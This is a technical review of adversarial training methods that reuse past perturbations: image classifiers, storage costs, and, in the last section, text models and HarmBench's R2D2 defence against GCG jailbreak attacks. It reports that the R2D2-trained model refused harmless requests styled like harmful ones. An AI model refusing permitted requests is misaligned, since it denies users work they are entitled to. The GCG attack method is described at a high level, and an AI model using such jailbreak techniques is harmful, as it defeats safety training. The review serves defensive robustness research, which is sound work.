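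Without the regularizer, the reused starts seem about six points better than random ones. Much of this gap is due to the collapse of the random-start run, which lost its robustness at epoch 74. The learning rate first dropped at epoch 100, so the run's best checkpoint had never trained at a low learning rate. On a shorter cyclic schedule, where the random start did not collapse, it reached 42.92%, about what the reused starts achieved over 110 epochs without the regularizer. The schedules differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that reusing a past perturbation mainly keeps longer training stable.

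On CIFAR-10, an image's own perturbation was barely better than one from another image, with or without the regularizer. On CIFAR-100, the image's own perturbation led by 0.8 points at the best checkpoint and 1.0 at the last. On Tiny ImageNet, it led by 0.8 points at the last checkpoint, but the best-checkpoint rows for the two methods are identical in every column, probably because of a copying error. Matching perturbations to images probably helps, but by about a point or less. On ImageNet, Jia and colleagues ran only FGSM-BP, which doesn't need to store perturbations for the whole dataset. At a budget of 8/255, it kept 14.3% accuracy under PGD-50, while FGSM with a random start fell to zero.

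If FGSM-MEP's 1.06-point lead over the equivalent FGSM-EP is due to chance, single runs are too noisy to detect a gap as small as the one between matched and borrowed perturbations.

Combining a stored starting perturbation with the regularizer also does not always prevent collapse. When Wang and colleagues reran FGSM-EP in nearly the same setting, its AutoAttack accuracy was 45.7% at the best checkpoint and 25.2% at the end. Between those checkpoints, its accuracy under FGSM rose from 65.0% to 73.8%, which usually indicates that a model has begun to overfit to the single-step attack. In the same comparison, FGSM-MEP's final checkpoint was also its best, with an AutoAttack accuracy of 48.2%.

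### One perturbation for many images

If a perturbation borrowed from another image works nearly as well as an image's own, one perturbation might serve a whole group of images. Pan, Li and Yao reached this idea by a different route in *Adversarial Initialization with Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2024). They pointed out that random crops and flips change the image in every epoch, so FGSM-MEP builds up a universal perturbation instead of refining one for a fixed input. A universal perturbation works on many inputs, though here the inputs are only different views of a single image.

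To test this, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and accumulated FGSM-MEP perturbations for both the training and test images, without training on the test images. They then added these perturbations, and fresh FGSM and PGD perturbations computed on the original images, to the originals and to augmented copies. The fresh perturbations fooled the model on the originals but lost much of their effect on the copies. The accumulated perturbations worked about equally well on both, and better than the fresh ones on the copies. This helps explain why FGSM-EP doesn't need ATTA's realignment. Over many epochs, the perturbation can develop a pattern that still works when the image shifts by a few pixels.

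Pan and colleagues then shared perturbations more widely. One version keeps a single δ for the whole dataset, and another keeps one per class, so an image with label y starts from δ_y. The third feeds the output of the network's second-to-last layer into a small extra network, which assigns the image to one of a fixed number of perturbations: 50 for CIFAR-10 (an average of one per 1,000 training images), 200 for CIFAR-100 and 300 for Tiny ImageNet. All three versions keep Jia's regularizer. In Pan and Yao's 2026 benchmark, the single and per-class versions came within 0.7 points of the per-image version under AutoAttack on all three datasets.

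The printed algorithm for the third version takes the gradient at x + δ, where δ is the shared perturbation, then adds a full-budget step to the clean image x. The attacked image in the main loss therefore doesn't include δ. Because δ affects only where the attack takes its gradient, strength can't accumulate in the finished perturbation as it does in ATTA. If such a start still gives most of the benefit, the gain has little to do with saving attack steps over many epochs.

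A possible weakness of the per-class version is that the label determines the starting point. Zhao and colleagues attribute collapse to models learning to predict the label from the perturbation, and a per-class δ contains that label information. If the per-class version builds its examples the same way, δ reaches the training loss only through the regularizer. LIET, a later method that Pan and Yao include in their benchmark, tries to prevent collapse by removing label information during training.

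### The convergence claim

Jia and colleagues support their starting points with a proposition. Let d be the number of values in an image, 3,072 for CIFAR-10. If the step size α is at most ε, and the attack step changes the perturbation by at most ε in L2 norm,

$$\|\delta - \delta_{\text{start}}\|_2 \le \epsilon,$$

then the proposition states that the average L2 norm of δ is at most ε/√d. For a random start they cite a much larger bound, ε√(d/3), and infer that reused starts reach a local optimum faster. The proposition fails, for several separate reasons.

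The premise that the perturbation changes by at most ε in L2 norm is almost never true. A sign step moves every value by α, so it changes the perturbation by up to α√d, or about 55α on CIFAR-10. To guarantee the premise, α would have to be below ε/55, which is 0.14/255 at a budget of 8/255. Clipping can make the change smaller, because values already at the bound don't move further out. But if m values move the full step, the change is at least α√m, so the premise holds only if m is at most (ε/α)². That is one of the 3,072 values when α = ε, and four when α = ε/2.

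When clipping makes the proposition's premise true, its conclusion is false. If all but one of the values are at the bound, the norm of δ is almost ε√d, or about 55ε. The proposition gives a norm of at most ε/55, which is too small by a factor of about 3,072.

The errors are visible in the proof in Jia and colleagues' supplement. It treats the stored start as uniform noise, although it is meant to show that the stored start is better than uniform noise. It also bounds each value of δ within ε/√d of zero, whereas the premise bounds the distance from the starting point. The last step drops a factor of d, because the proof sums d terms of at most ε²/d each, so the squared norm is at most ε² and the norm is at most ε, not ε/√d.

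The comparison with random starts is also wrong. Uniform noise has a norm of about ε√(d/3), or 32ε, before the attack step. After a step of length ε and clipping, the root-mean-square norm is ε√(2d/3), or 45ε. A stored perturbation whose gradient signs stay the same reaches 55ε, so reuse makes perturbations larger, as expected if they get stronger over epochs. A small norm would not indicate convergence either. The gradient shrinks near a local optimum, but a sign step has the same length however small the gradient is. Jia and colleagues (2023) repeat the proposition, but none of the experiments depend on it.

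### Two follow-ups

That 2023 paper introduced FGSM-PGK, which changes FGSM-MEP in two ways. The first is to weight each new gradient sign by the quality of the attack:

$$G^{(j+1)} = \mu\, G^{(j)} + \Gamma s, \qquad \Gamma = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy on adversarial examples}}{\text{accuracy on clean examples}}$$

Unlike the original momentum, this version can override the newest gradient, but only rarely if Γ is averaged over a batch. With μ = 0.3, the older signs add up to at most 0.43 times their typical weight. They outweigh the newest one only if Γ falls below 43% of its recent level, which means that attack success has dropped by more than half. This happens at the onset of collapse, when the older gradients are more reliable than the newest, but not in stable training, where the weighting has no effect.

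The ablation by Jia and colleagues agrees with this. With the regularizer, the weighted start reached 49.02% under AutoAttack, against 49.00% for plain FGSM-MEP.

The second change accounts for most of the further gain. FGSM-PGK keeps a running average of the model's weights and gives less influence to weights from periods when the attack was failing. It does so by raising the decay rate κ, the share of the old average that survives each update, whenever the ratio Λ of adversarial to clean accuracy reaches a threshold ν:

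$$\tilde\kappa = \frac{\Lambda}{\nu}\,\kappa \quad \text{when } \Lambda \ge \nu$$

Since κ is normally 0.999, the printed formula gives a rate above 1 almost as soon as Λ passes the threshold, which would give the new weights a negative coefficient. An implementation presumably caps the rate at 1, which would freeze the average until the attack recovers. With averaging, the regularized model reached 49.51%.

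The averaging also works without stored perturbations. Without the regularizer, it raised FGSM with a random start to 46.63%, slightly above the 46.08% for the weighted stored start. On the larger WRN-34-10, FGSM-PGK reached 53.28%, compared with 50.11% for the 2022 method, but the paper does not report how much each component contributed to that gain.

FGSM-MEP-CS keeps the momentum start and adds a method for making the training loss converge smoothly. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training via Self-Knowledge Guidance* (2024) describes smooth convergence as a way to eliminate collapse. FGSM-RS-CS uses the same method with a random start, and it was more robust than FGSM-MEP-CS under AutoAttack on all three datasets in Pan and Yao's benchmark.

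### Training on last epoch's examples

All these methods use an old perturbation to make a new one. In *MemLoss*, Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025) instead keep the fresh 10-step attack on every image and add the old adversarial example to the training loss as extra data. They argue that models forget because the decision boundary moves in each epoch to fit the newest adversarial examples, and may then misclassify examples from the previous epoch that the model had learned to handle.

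They illustrate this with a two-dimensional, two-class problem, on which they trained a small network with PGD for 120 epochs. The decision boundary after epoch 116 fitted that epoch's adversarial examples, but misclassified more of those from epoch 115 than the previous boundary had. Zheng and colleagues' transfer measurements are consistent with this, since perturbations from recent checkpoints kept most of their effect on CIFAR-10. But those measurements don't show that the model had ever learned to resist the perturbations, so they aren't evidence of forgetting.

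MemLoss adds the following term to the TRADES loss in epoch n:

$$\sum_{k=n-K}^{n-1} \beta'_k \cdot \mathrm{KL}\left(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x'_k)\right)\cdot\left(1 - p_y(x'_k)\right)$$

Here x′ₖ is the image's adversarial example from epoch k, and KL measures the difference between two probability distributions. The last factor is one minus the probability the model assigns to the correct class, so old examples that still fool the model count for more. The old examples do not change after the epoch in which they were made.

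Mahdi and colleagues found that reusing examples from only one past epoch (K = 1) worked better than reusing them from several. This result fits poorly with the forgetting argument, because a model has had more time to forget older examples and should benefit more from seeing them again. The likely reason is that, without refinement, an example from several epochs back may no longer be an effective attack.

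The results are for ResNet-18 networks with a perturbation budget of 8/255. HAT is another method for trading off clean accuracy against robustness, and SVHN is a dataset of photographs of house numbers.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 (clean / AutoAttack) | CIFAR-100 (clean / AutoAttack) | SVHN (clean / AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 82.85% / 48.84% | 54.26% / 21.98% | 90.49% / 49.65% |
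| TRADES with MemLoss | 83.08% / 49.79% | 56.81% / 24.24% | 90.10% / 51.58% |
| HAT | 84.35% / 47.41% | 55.99% / 21.74% | 91.79% / 51.13% |
| HAT with MemLoss | 85.51% / 49.24% | 59.84% / 22.76% | 91.40% / 51.71% |

The gains are small but mostly consistent. On the CIFAR datasets, clean accuracy and robustness both rise, which is unusual because a heavier robustness term in TRADES normally lowers clean accuracy. Mahdi and colleagues also varied the weight of the TRADES term and found that MemLoss was more robust at similar levels of clean accuracy, so heavier regularization alone doesn't explain the improvement. At a budget of 12/255, the gain in robustness shrank to 0.3 points, while clean accuracy rose by three points. They chose the best checkpoint by its accuracy on test images, which probably inflates all the scores a little.

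These experiments don't show whether the memory is responsible. MemLoss gives the model two adversarial versions of each image per update, while TRADES gives it one. Replacing the old example with a second fresh one, or with last epoch's perturbation from another image, would test whether the old example contributes anything beyond more data. Mahdi and colleagues only compared different ways of using the old example. Dropping the weighting factor lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 48.87% to 48.60%, but they also changed the other loss weights between the two runs.

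MemLoss saves no attack steps. It still runs all ten for every image, and then needs another gradient pass for the old example. It belongs with the reuse methods because it stores old examples, but its purpose is higher accuracy, not faster training.

### Fusing old and new examples

FGSM-PCO, by Wang and colleagues, does save attack steps. It takes one step from last epoch's adversarial example x*, with g for the sign of the gradient there, and trains on a mixture of the old example and an amplified new one:

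$$x_{\text{train}} = \lambda\, x^* + (1-\lambda)\left(x^* + \gamma\epsilon\, g\right)$$

The mixing weight λ is the model's confidence in the correct class on the new example x* + εg, and γ is 2. When a model begins to collapse, it becomes confident on single-step examples, so λ approaches 1 and the mixture shifts back to the old example.

The formula is easier to interpret after cancelling terms:

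$$x_{\text{train}} = x^* + 2(1-\lambda)\,\epsilon\, g$$

So the fusion is a one-step refinement whose step size depends on the image: 0.2ε at a confidence of 0.9, ε at 0.5 and 1.8ε at 0.1. ATAS does almost the reverse, shortening the step for images with large gradients, which are often the ones the model is unsure about. Both methods avoided collapse in their developers' experiments, so large steps on uncertain images may be less dangerous than Huang and colleagues' results suggest, at least when a stored perturbation is already near the bound. The difference may also come from what the two methods measure. High confidence on an example that has just taken a full attack step suggests that the attack has failed, which a gradient norm doesn't directly show.

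The printed algorithm adds a full step of ε to the stored example in every epoch but has no projection step. Without projection, the example could drift far outside the budget, so a working version must include that step. Wang and colleagues want the model to predict consistently on the old, new and fused examples, but the printed loss subtracts the distance between the model's outputs on the fused and new examples. Minimizing that loss would push those outputs apart, so the minus sign may be a misprint.

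On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, FGSM-PCO had higher accuracy than FGSM-MEP under PGD-10 (56.3% against 55.1%) and slightly lower accuracy under AutoAttack (48.0% against 48.2%). Its stronger advantage is stability. When Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-100 ten times with each method, FGSM-MEP collapsed in six runs, FGSM with a random start in all ten, and FGSM-PCO in none. On Tiny ImageNet, FGSM-PCO did lose robustness late in training, with PGD-10 accuracy falling from 18.2% to 14.6%, but FGSM-MEP fell from 16.8% to 3.1%.

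FGSM-PCO can also restore robustness after a model has collapsed. Wang and colleagues showed this by switching to it after plain FGSM training collapsed at epoch 16 on CIFAR-10 and after FGSM-MEP collapsed at epoch 50 on Tiny ImageNet. The old examples may not be the only reason for the recovery, because if the switch starts the method from scratch, the first "old" examples are clean images plus random noise, and the gradients would come from the collapsed model. Wang and colleagues expect the confidence-based mixing to work less well with very many classes. Confidence in the correct class tends to be lower there, which would keep λ small and the steps close to 2ε even when training is going well.

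## What it costs to store a perturbation for every example

Methods that keep a separate perturbation for each training image must store at least one array per image. The storage needed depends on the dataset, not the network. It is trivial for CIFAR-10 but a serious obstacle for ImageNet.

### The arithmetic

With n training images, d values per image, b bits per value and a arrays per image, the store takes

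$$M = \frac{a \cdot n \cdot d \cdot b}{8}\ \text{bytes}$$

Programs usually store perturbations as 32-bit numbers. For one perturbation array per image, the formula gives the sizes below, where 1 GB is a billion bytes. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, Tiny ImageNet 100,000 and ImageNet 1.28 million.

| Dataset and stored size | Values per image | 32-bit numbers | 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
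| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 0.61 GB | 0.15 GB |
| CIFAR-10, padded to 40 × 40 | 4,800 | 0.96 GB | 0.24 GB |
| Tiny ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 4.9 GB | 1.2 GB |
| Tiny ImageNet, padded to 72 × 72 | 15,552 | 6.2 GB | 1.6 GB |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 771 GB | 193 GB |
| ImageNet, shrunk to 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 15.7 GB | 3.9 GB |

The padded sizes apply to methods that use inverse data augmentation, such as ATTA. The 4-pixel border adds 56% to storage on CIFAR-10 but only 27% on Tiny ImageNet, whose images are larger. FGSM-MEP stores two arrays per image, which would take about 1.5 TB on ImageNet. Jia and colleagues ran only FGSM-BP there because of the storage required.

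Eight bits are enough for each perturbation value because the range is narrow. Spreading 256 levels evenly between −8/255 and 8/255 gives a rounding error of at most 0.4% of the budget. In some settings, rounding loses nothing. For example, if the perturbation starts at zero and the step is 4/255, every value is a whole number of 255ths between −8 and 8. If the step equals the budget, a pixel's perturbation can only be −ε, 0 or ε, except in very dark or bright pixels, where clipping to the valid range can produce other values. Two bits per value would then be enough, and storage for ImageNet would shrink to 48 GB.

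### What the benchmark measured

In their 2026 benchmark, Pan and Yao measured each method's peak GPU memory with the same batch size of 128 and an 18-layer network. GAT, in the table below, is a useful control because it adds a smoothness term to the training loss but stores no perturbations.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM with a random start | 1.39 GB | 4.56 GB |
| PGD training with weight averaging | 1.39 GB | 4.56 GB |
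| FGSM-UAP (one shared perturbation) | 1.40 GB | 4.58 GB |
| GAT | 1.90 GB | 6.57 GB |
| FGSM-PCO | 2.54 GB | 13.84 GB |
| FGSM-PGI (Jia and colleagues' method) | 2.54 GB | 18.57 GB |
| FGSM-MEP-CS | 3.66 GB | 21.21 GB |

PGD training takes far longer than FGSM training but needs no more memory, because the program discards the intermediate results of each attack step before starting the next. Reusing perturbations across epochs takes less time than PGD training but needs more memory, because the program must store a perturbation for every example.

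FGSM-PGI used 1.15 GB more memory than PGD training on CIFAR-10 and 14 GB more on Tiny ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 gap matches two arrays per image almost exactly if the benchmark counts in binary gigabytes (1.07 billion bytes), as GPU software often does. FGSM-MEP requires two arrays, and the benchmark's description of FGSM-PGI as accumulating gradient information over training fits that version. The Tiny ImageNet gap is about three arrays. A temporary copy of one array could account for the third, but it is unclear why that copy would not also appear on CIFAR-10. FGSM-PCO's gap is two arrays on both datasets.

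The regularizer in Jia and colleagues' loss could account for part of the gap, but probably only a small part. GAT's extra loss term raised peak memory by only 0.5 GB on CIFAR-10 and 2 GB on Tiny ImageNet. FGSM-UAP uses the same regularizer as FGSM-PGI, yet it needed almost exactly as much memory as plain FGSM. The stored perturbations therefore account for most of the gap on CIFAR-10 and nearly all of it on Tiny ImageNet.

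These ratios would be smaller with a larger network, because memory for weights and intermediate results grows with the network and the batch while the store stays the same size. But a total of 18.57 GB for an 18-layer network on 64 × 64 images already exceeds the memory of many graphics cards, including the 11 GB RTX 2080 Ti on which Zheng and colleagues timed ATTA.

### GPU memory, main memory or disk

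The perturbations can be stored in main memory instead of on the GPU, which would free almost all of the extra 14 GB of GPU memory and slow training by about 1%. A batch of 128 Tiny ImageNet perturbations takes 6.3 MB in 32-bit numbers, and an ordinary connection between main memory and a GPU carries roughly 12 GB per second. Loading and saving a batch would therefore take about a millisecond, compared with the roughly 146 milliseconds that FGSM-PGI spent on each batch in the benchmark.

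Huang and colleagues kept their perturbations in GPU memory and describe the resulting delay as negligible, which their timings mostly support. On a large network, WRN-28-10, ATTA took 1.70 hours on CIFAR-10 and FGSM with a random start took 1.67. On a ResNet-18, the times were 0.30 and 0.22 hours, a difference of about ten seconds per epoch. Loading perturbations and applying crops and flips to them takes about as long on any network, so the delay is noticeable only when the network is fast.

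For ImageNet, Huang and colleagues ruled out disk storage because frequent loading and saving would slow training significantly. The size of the slowdown depends on the disk. Their ResNet-18 took 45.8 hours for 90 epochs on two GPUs, or about half an hour per epoch. With a full-size 32-bit store, training would have to read and write 771 GB each per epoch, or 0.42 GB per second in each direction. A mechanical hard disk can't keep up, but a fast solid-state drive can, especially since the batch order is set in advance and the program can load each batch early. With 8-bit numbers, the rate falls to about 0.1 GB per second, and the whole store, at 193 GB, would fit in the main memory of a large server. A faster network or more GPUs would raise the required rate in proportion.

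With several GPUs, each one can hold the perturbations for its own share of the images. The training program must then send each image to the same GPU in every epoch instead of reshuffling the whole dataset across GPUs. Storing perturbations also complicates restarts after an interruption, because the program must either save them with the weights or resume with fresh ones. Resuming with fresh perturbations should do little harm, since ATTA already discards its perturbations every ten epochs on CIFAR-10.

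### Storing perturbations at low resolution

For both ATTA and ATAS, Huang and colleagues instead shrink each finished ImageNet perturbation from 224 × 224 to 32 × 32 before storing it, then enlarge it when the image next comes up. This cuts storage by a factor of 49, to 15.7 GB. The gradient step still runs at full resolution, so only the carried-over part of the perturbation loses detail.

They justify this by the local structure of adversarial perturbations, in which neighbouring pixels tend to need similar changes. Shrinking the perturbation loses little where that holds, but can lose nearly everything where neighbouring pixels need different changes. Each stored value represents a block of 7 × 7 pixels. If shrinking averages the block, 49 independent values of +ε and −ε average to about ε/7 in size, so fine-grained patterns mostly disappear and the enlarged perturbation keeps only the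 smooth part. The initial noise nearly disappears too, so training starts close to the clean images.

In Huang and colleagues' ImageNet experiments at a budget of 2/255, ATTA with low-resolution storage still beat FGSM with a random start under AutoAttack, by 2.8 points on a ResNet-18 and 1.4 points on a ResNet-50. They did not compare it with full-resolution storage, so it is unknown how much accuracy shrinking the perturbations loses. The step size may explain why low-resolution storage worked this well. If they kept ATTA's CIFAR-10 step of 4/255, it was twice the budget, so each step completely overwrote the stored perturbation. With shorter steps, the quality of the stored perturbation would matter more.

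### Storing fewer perturbations

The other way to save memory is to stop matching perturbations to images. FGSM-BP stores one batch of perturbations, which takes 0.15 GB for 256 ImageNet images. Sharing one perturbation across the whole dataset takes even less. Pan, Li and Yao's version, with 300 shared perturbations for Tiny ImageNet, takes 15 MB, and its measured peak memory use was 4.60 GB, 0.04 GB more than plain FGSM. On ImageNet, one perturbation per class would take 0.6 GB. Using these starting perturbations reduced robustness little or not at all on CIFAR-10, so storing one per image seems hard to justify for methods that take a full-budget step. It is easier to justify for ATTA, which takes shorter steps.

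### An example must come round again

Buying more storage or compressing the perturbations can solve the memory problem. It is harder to get around the need for each image to return while its old perturbation still works. Ordinary CIFAR-10 training meets this need, since each image comes back every 391 updates for 30 to 110 epochs. Much of the training behind the most robust CIFAR-10 models no longer does, because it uses so many images from generative models that the same one seldom appears twice.

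In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a very large network, WideResNet-94-16, that reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255. Training used 500 million samples, drawn from 300 million different synthetic images and the 50,000 real ones at a ratio of seven synthetic to one real. Each synthetic image therefore appeared about one and a half times on average, and each real image about 1,250 times.

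This model still ranks first on the RobustBench leaderboard, in the version stored in April 2026. The second entry, MeanSparse, modifies the same network after training, so it relies on the same training data. *VanillaBench*, published in July 2026, instead ranks MeanSparse first because it uses MeanSparse's AutoAttack score of 75.28%, while the leaderboard counts a stronger attack that lowers the score to 73.10%.

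In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues reported 74.97% with a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches. They drew from a pool of 50 million synthetic images, mixing four with each real image. They give run lengths in epochs. The table assumes that all their runs used this pool and that an epoch means 50,000 samples, as it does for Bartoldson and colleagues.

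| Model | AutoAttack accuracy | Different synthetic images | Times each synthetic image appears | Times each real image appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 73.71% | 300 million | 1.5 | 1,250 |
| ViT-B/2, 2,000 epochs (Wu and colleagues) | 71.31% | 50 million | 1.6 | 400 |
| ViT-B/2, 6,000 epochs (Wu and colleagues) | 72.52% | 50 million | 4.8 | 1,200 |
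| ViT-L/2, 10,000 epochs (Wu and colleagues) | 74.97% | 50 million | 8 | 2,000 |

In this setting an "epoch" no longer means a pass through the data, and a run of 2,000 epochs may show hardly any synthetic image more than once. Bartoldson and colleagues also trained a model on synthetic images alone, showing each one once, and it reached 71.7%, above the previous record of 71.07%. Reuse can't help such a run, because no image has an earlier perturbation to load.

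For the 300-million-image run, one-step reuse would be little better than FGSM. Each image would get a one-step perturbation the first time it appears and a two-step perturbation the second time. The average over all appearances would be about 1.3 steps, compared with 5.5 for ATTA-1 over ten epochs on ordinary CIFAR-10. Storing the perturbations as 32-bit numbers would take 3.7 TB, and about half of them would never be used again.

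The perturbations that did return would be old. If the program goes through one 100-million-image dataset at a time, an image comes back after about 56,000 updates on average, or about 61,000 for the vision transformers. Zheng and colleagues' transfer measurements cover gaps of at most three epochs, or about 1,200 updates, so they don't support reuse over such long gaps. Perturbations might stay effective for longer late in training, when the learning rate is low, but this is untested. Showing each synthetic image several times in quick succession would shorten the gap but make batches less varied.

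Perturbations for the real images are easier to store and reuse. In Bartoldson and colleagues' run, each real image returns after about 195 updates, half the usual gap on CIFAR-10, and storing the perturbations takes under a gigabyte. By their count, a training iteration with ten attack steps takes as much computation as 27 forward runs of the network, and cutting the attack to one step would reduce that to nine. Only one sample in eight is real, so shortening the attack for real images alone would save about 8% of the total computation. Shortening it for every sample would save two thirds, in a run that used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The runs that use the most computation therefore have the most to gain from shorter attacks but the least opportunity to reuse old perturbations.

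Pan and Yao ban synthetic data from their benchmark to keep the comparison between methods fair, and train for 100 epochs on the original images. This is the best setting for reuse methods. FGSM-BP and the universal perturbations never need the same image twice, so they could in principle train on an endless stream of new images. But their published tests also repeat the same images for about a hundred epochs, so it is unclear whether they would stay stable on such a stream.

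## Reuse in text classifiers and language models

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker can only swap or add whole tokens, whereas an image attack can change every pixel slightly. The attacker can use the gradient to find swaps that might help, but has to run the model to check whether they do. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single prompt has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token endings.

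Some researchers search over real tokens, testing many candidates at each step. Others perturb the embeddings, the vectors that the model converts tokens into before processing them. Embeddings are continuous, so FGSM and PGD work on them much as they do on pixels, although the perturbed vectors usually don't match any real text.

### Starting from last epoch's signs

Yang and colleagues perturbed the embeddings of BERT. Their method, FAT, takes one gradient step from a start that copies the signs of the example's last perturbation, δ′:

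$$\delta_{\text{start}} = \frac{U(0,\epsilon_0)\odot \mathrm{sign}(\delta')}{\sqrt{nd}}, \qquad \delta = \delta_{\text{start}} + \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

Here n is the number of words, d is the number of values per word, and g is the gradient at the start. U(0, ε₀) gives each value a random size, and ⊙ multiplies value by value. Yang and colleagues set ε₀ to 0.05 and ε to 0.2.

The old perturbation contributes little to the new one. The starting perturbation has an L2 norm of about ε₀/√3, or 0.029, which is a seventh of the norm of the gradient step. Perturbations therefore can't get stronger over epochs as they do in ATTA. But the method stores only one bit per value. For the 25,000 film reviews in IMDB, that takes about 0.6 GB, compared with 21 GB for full perturbations in 32-bit numbers.

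Because the start is weak, copying its signs may explain little of the 77% to 97% agreement between successive perturbations. If the new gradient were unrelated to the old one and its values followed a normal distribution, the copied signs would raise agreement only from 50% to about 55%. But if a few words dominate the gradient, which seems likely in a review of 268 words, the gradient is tiny in most dimensions and the start determines the sign there. Comparing perturbations from random starts in successive epochs would remove this effect.

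Yang and colleagues tested the trained models on 800 texts per dataset. AGNEWS is a set of news articles sorted by topic, and the task in QNLI is to judge whether a sentence answers a question. Each cell gives accuracy under three attacks, TextFooler, BERT-Attack and TextBugger, which replace words or alter their spelling.

| Start of the perturbation | Gradient passes relative to FAT | IMDB | AGNEWS | QNLI |
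|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 67.3 / 49.8 / 70.4% | 60.8 / 48.6 / 65.9% | 44.8 / 28.1 / 39.4% |
| Last epoch's signs (FAT) | 1 | 70.8 / 55.1 / 75.0% | 62.3 / 48.0 / 63.6% | 48.3 / 33.0 / 44.3% |
| FAT, updated every second epoch | 3/4 | 68.8 / 50.0 / 70.1% | 60.4 / 48.5 / 64.4% | 48.4 / 33.9 / 43.5% |
| FAT, updated every third epoch | 2/3 | 64.0 / 43.1 / 68.1% | 60.1 / 47.8 / 63.3% | 45.8 / 32.5 / 40.9% |

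Reusing the old signs adds 3.5 to 5.3 points on IMDB and QNLI. On AGNEWS, it helps against one attack and hurts against the other two. With 800 texts, chance alone can shift the difference between two models by about 2.5 points, so the AGNEWS results are consistent with no effect.

Most of FAT's robustness comes from something other than reusing perturbations. On IMDB, FAT with a random start had 67.3% accuracy under TextFooler, compared with 24.5% for ordinary fine-tuning and 26.3% for training with five-step PGD. PGD and FAT used the same number of gradient passes, since PGD ran for 10 epochs with six passes each and FAT for 30 epochs with two. However, Yang and colleagues copied both baseline figures from an earlier paper, and the runs may have differed in other ways, including the size of the perturbation.

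In the last two rows, the model trains on the stored perturbation unchanged in the epochs between updates. On AGNEWS and QNLI, training on perturbations that are one epoch old barely reduces robustness. On IMDB, updating every second epoch does about as well as a fresh random start in every epoch, with a quarter fewer passes, but updating every third epoch does worse.

Robustness on IMDB also declined when training ran past 30 epochs. Yang and colleagues attribute this to perturbations becoming too similar from one epoch to the next. If they are right, occasionally resetting the perturbations might help, but they did not test this. Overfitting to the 25,000 reviews would explain the decline equally well.

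### A small pool of persistent attacks

Searching over real tokens takes far more computation. The best-known method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens in part of the prompt, runs the model on many of the resulting prompts, and keeps the best one. In *HarmBench*, a benchmark of 510 harmful requests for testing attacks and defences, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) report that a single GCG attack on a 7-billion-parameter model took 20 minutes on an A100 data-centre GPU.

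To make training against GCG affordable, they borrowed the idea of carrying attacks forward from "free" adversarial training. Their method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense or R2D2, keeps a pool of 180 test cases. Each case consists of a prompt under attack and a target, the text of a harmful reply that the attack tries to elicit. Training runs for 500 model updates, and each update goes as follows:

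1. The program draws 8 of the 180 cases at random.
2. It improves each of them with 5 GCG steps against the current model, starting from the stored prompt.
3. It computes the training loss on the improved prompts and on ordinary conversations.
4. It updates the model and keeps the improved prompts in the pool.
5. After every 50 updates, it resets 20% of the pool, or 36 cases.

With x for the attacked prompt, t for the harmful target and r for a fixed refusal, the loss is

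$$-\log\left(1 - p_\theta(t \mid x)\right) \;-\; \log p_\theta(r \mid x) \;+\; L_{\text{chat}}$$

The first term makes the harmful reply less likely, the second makes the refusal more likely, and the third keeps the model useful in normal conversation.

A case is revisited about once every 22 updates, compared with about 391 for an image perturbation on CIFAR-10, so it has much less time to become outdated. At the stated reset rate, a case lasts about 250 updates on average, which gives it 11 visits and about 56 attack steps. Without persistence, each of the 4,000 visits would need a full 20-minute attack, for a total of about 1,300 GPU-hours. The actual run took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours, including the model updates.

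Resetting part of the pool has a similar effect to ATTA's periodic reset, though Mazeika and colleagues say they do it to keep the pool diverse. GCG changes a prompt a little at a time, so a case can get stuck where no small change helps, and the model then trains on nearly the same text repeatedly. With only 180 cases, the model could learn to refuse those particular prompts without resisting new ones. A reset case begins a new search against the current weights, so resetting also removes stale attacks. The partial reset weakens training less than ATTA's full reset does, because four fifths of the pool keeps its accumulated steps.

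Mazeika and colleagues trained Mistral 7B this way. GCG got the model to produce the harmful behaviour in 5.9% of tests, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, a model of the same size that Meta had trained for safety. This was the most favourable test for R2D2, because it trains against GCG. The gains were smaller against dissimilar attacks, such as those in which a second language model writes the prompts. Averaged over all the attacks, the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat were more robust than the R2D2 model. Later attacks of a different form succeeded against the R2D2 model.

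The model also became somewhat less useful, scoring 6.0 on a test of general conversation where a standard version of Mistral 7B scored 6.5. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) found in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* that it often refused harmless requests phrased in the same grammatical style as the harmful ones. Their method also trains on a single fixed refusal but produced far fewer of these mistakes, so the fixed refusal can't be the whole explanation. Overfitting to a small pool may be part of it.

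### Pools that grow

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, also keep old attacks, but their pool grows. They trained text classifiers, such as spam detectors, in rounds. In each round, they attacked the current model, added the successful attacks to the pool and trained the model on a sample of 1,000 examples.

He, Lin and colleagues (2026) reimplemented this scheme in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*. In each round, the program attacks 200 texts and draws four fifths of the training sample from the pool. It ranks the stored attacks by a mixed score favoring high loss and recent discovery, then draws an attack of rank q with probability proportional to e^(−0.005q). In a pool of 1,000 attacks, the top 200 would supply about 64% of the draws and the bottom 200 about 1%.

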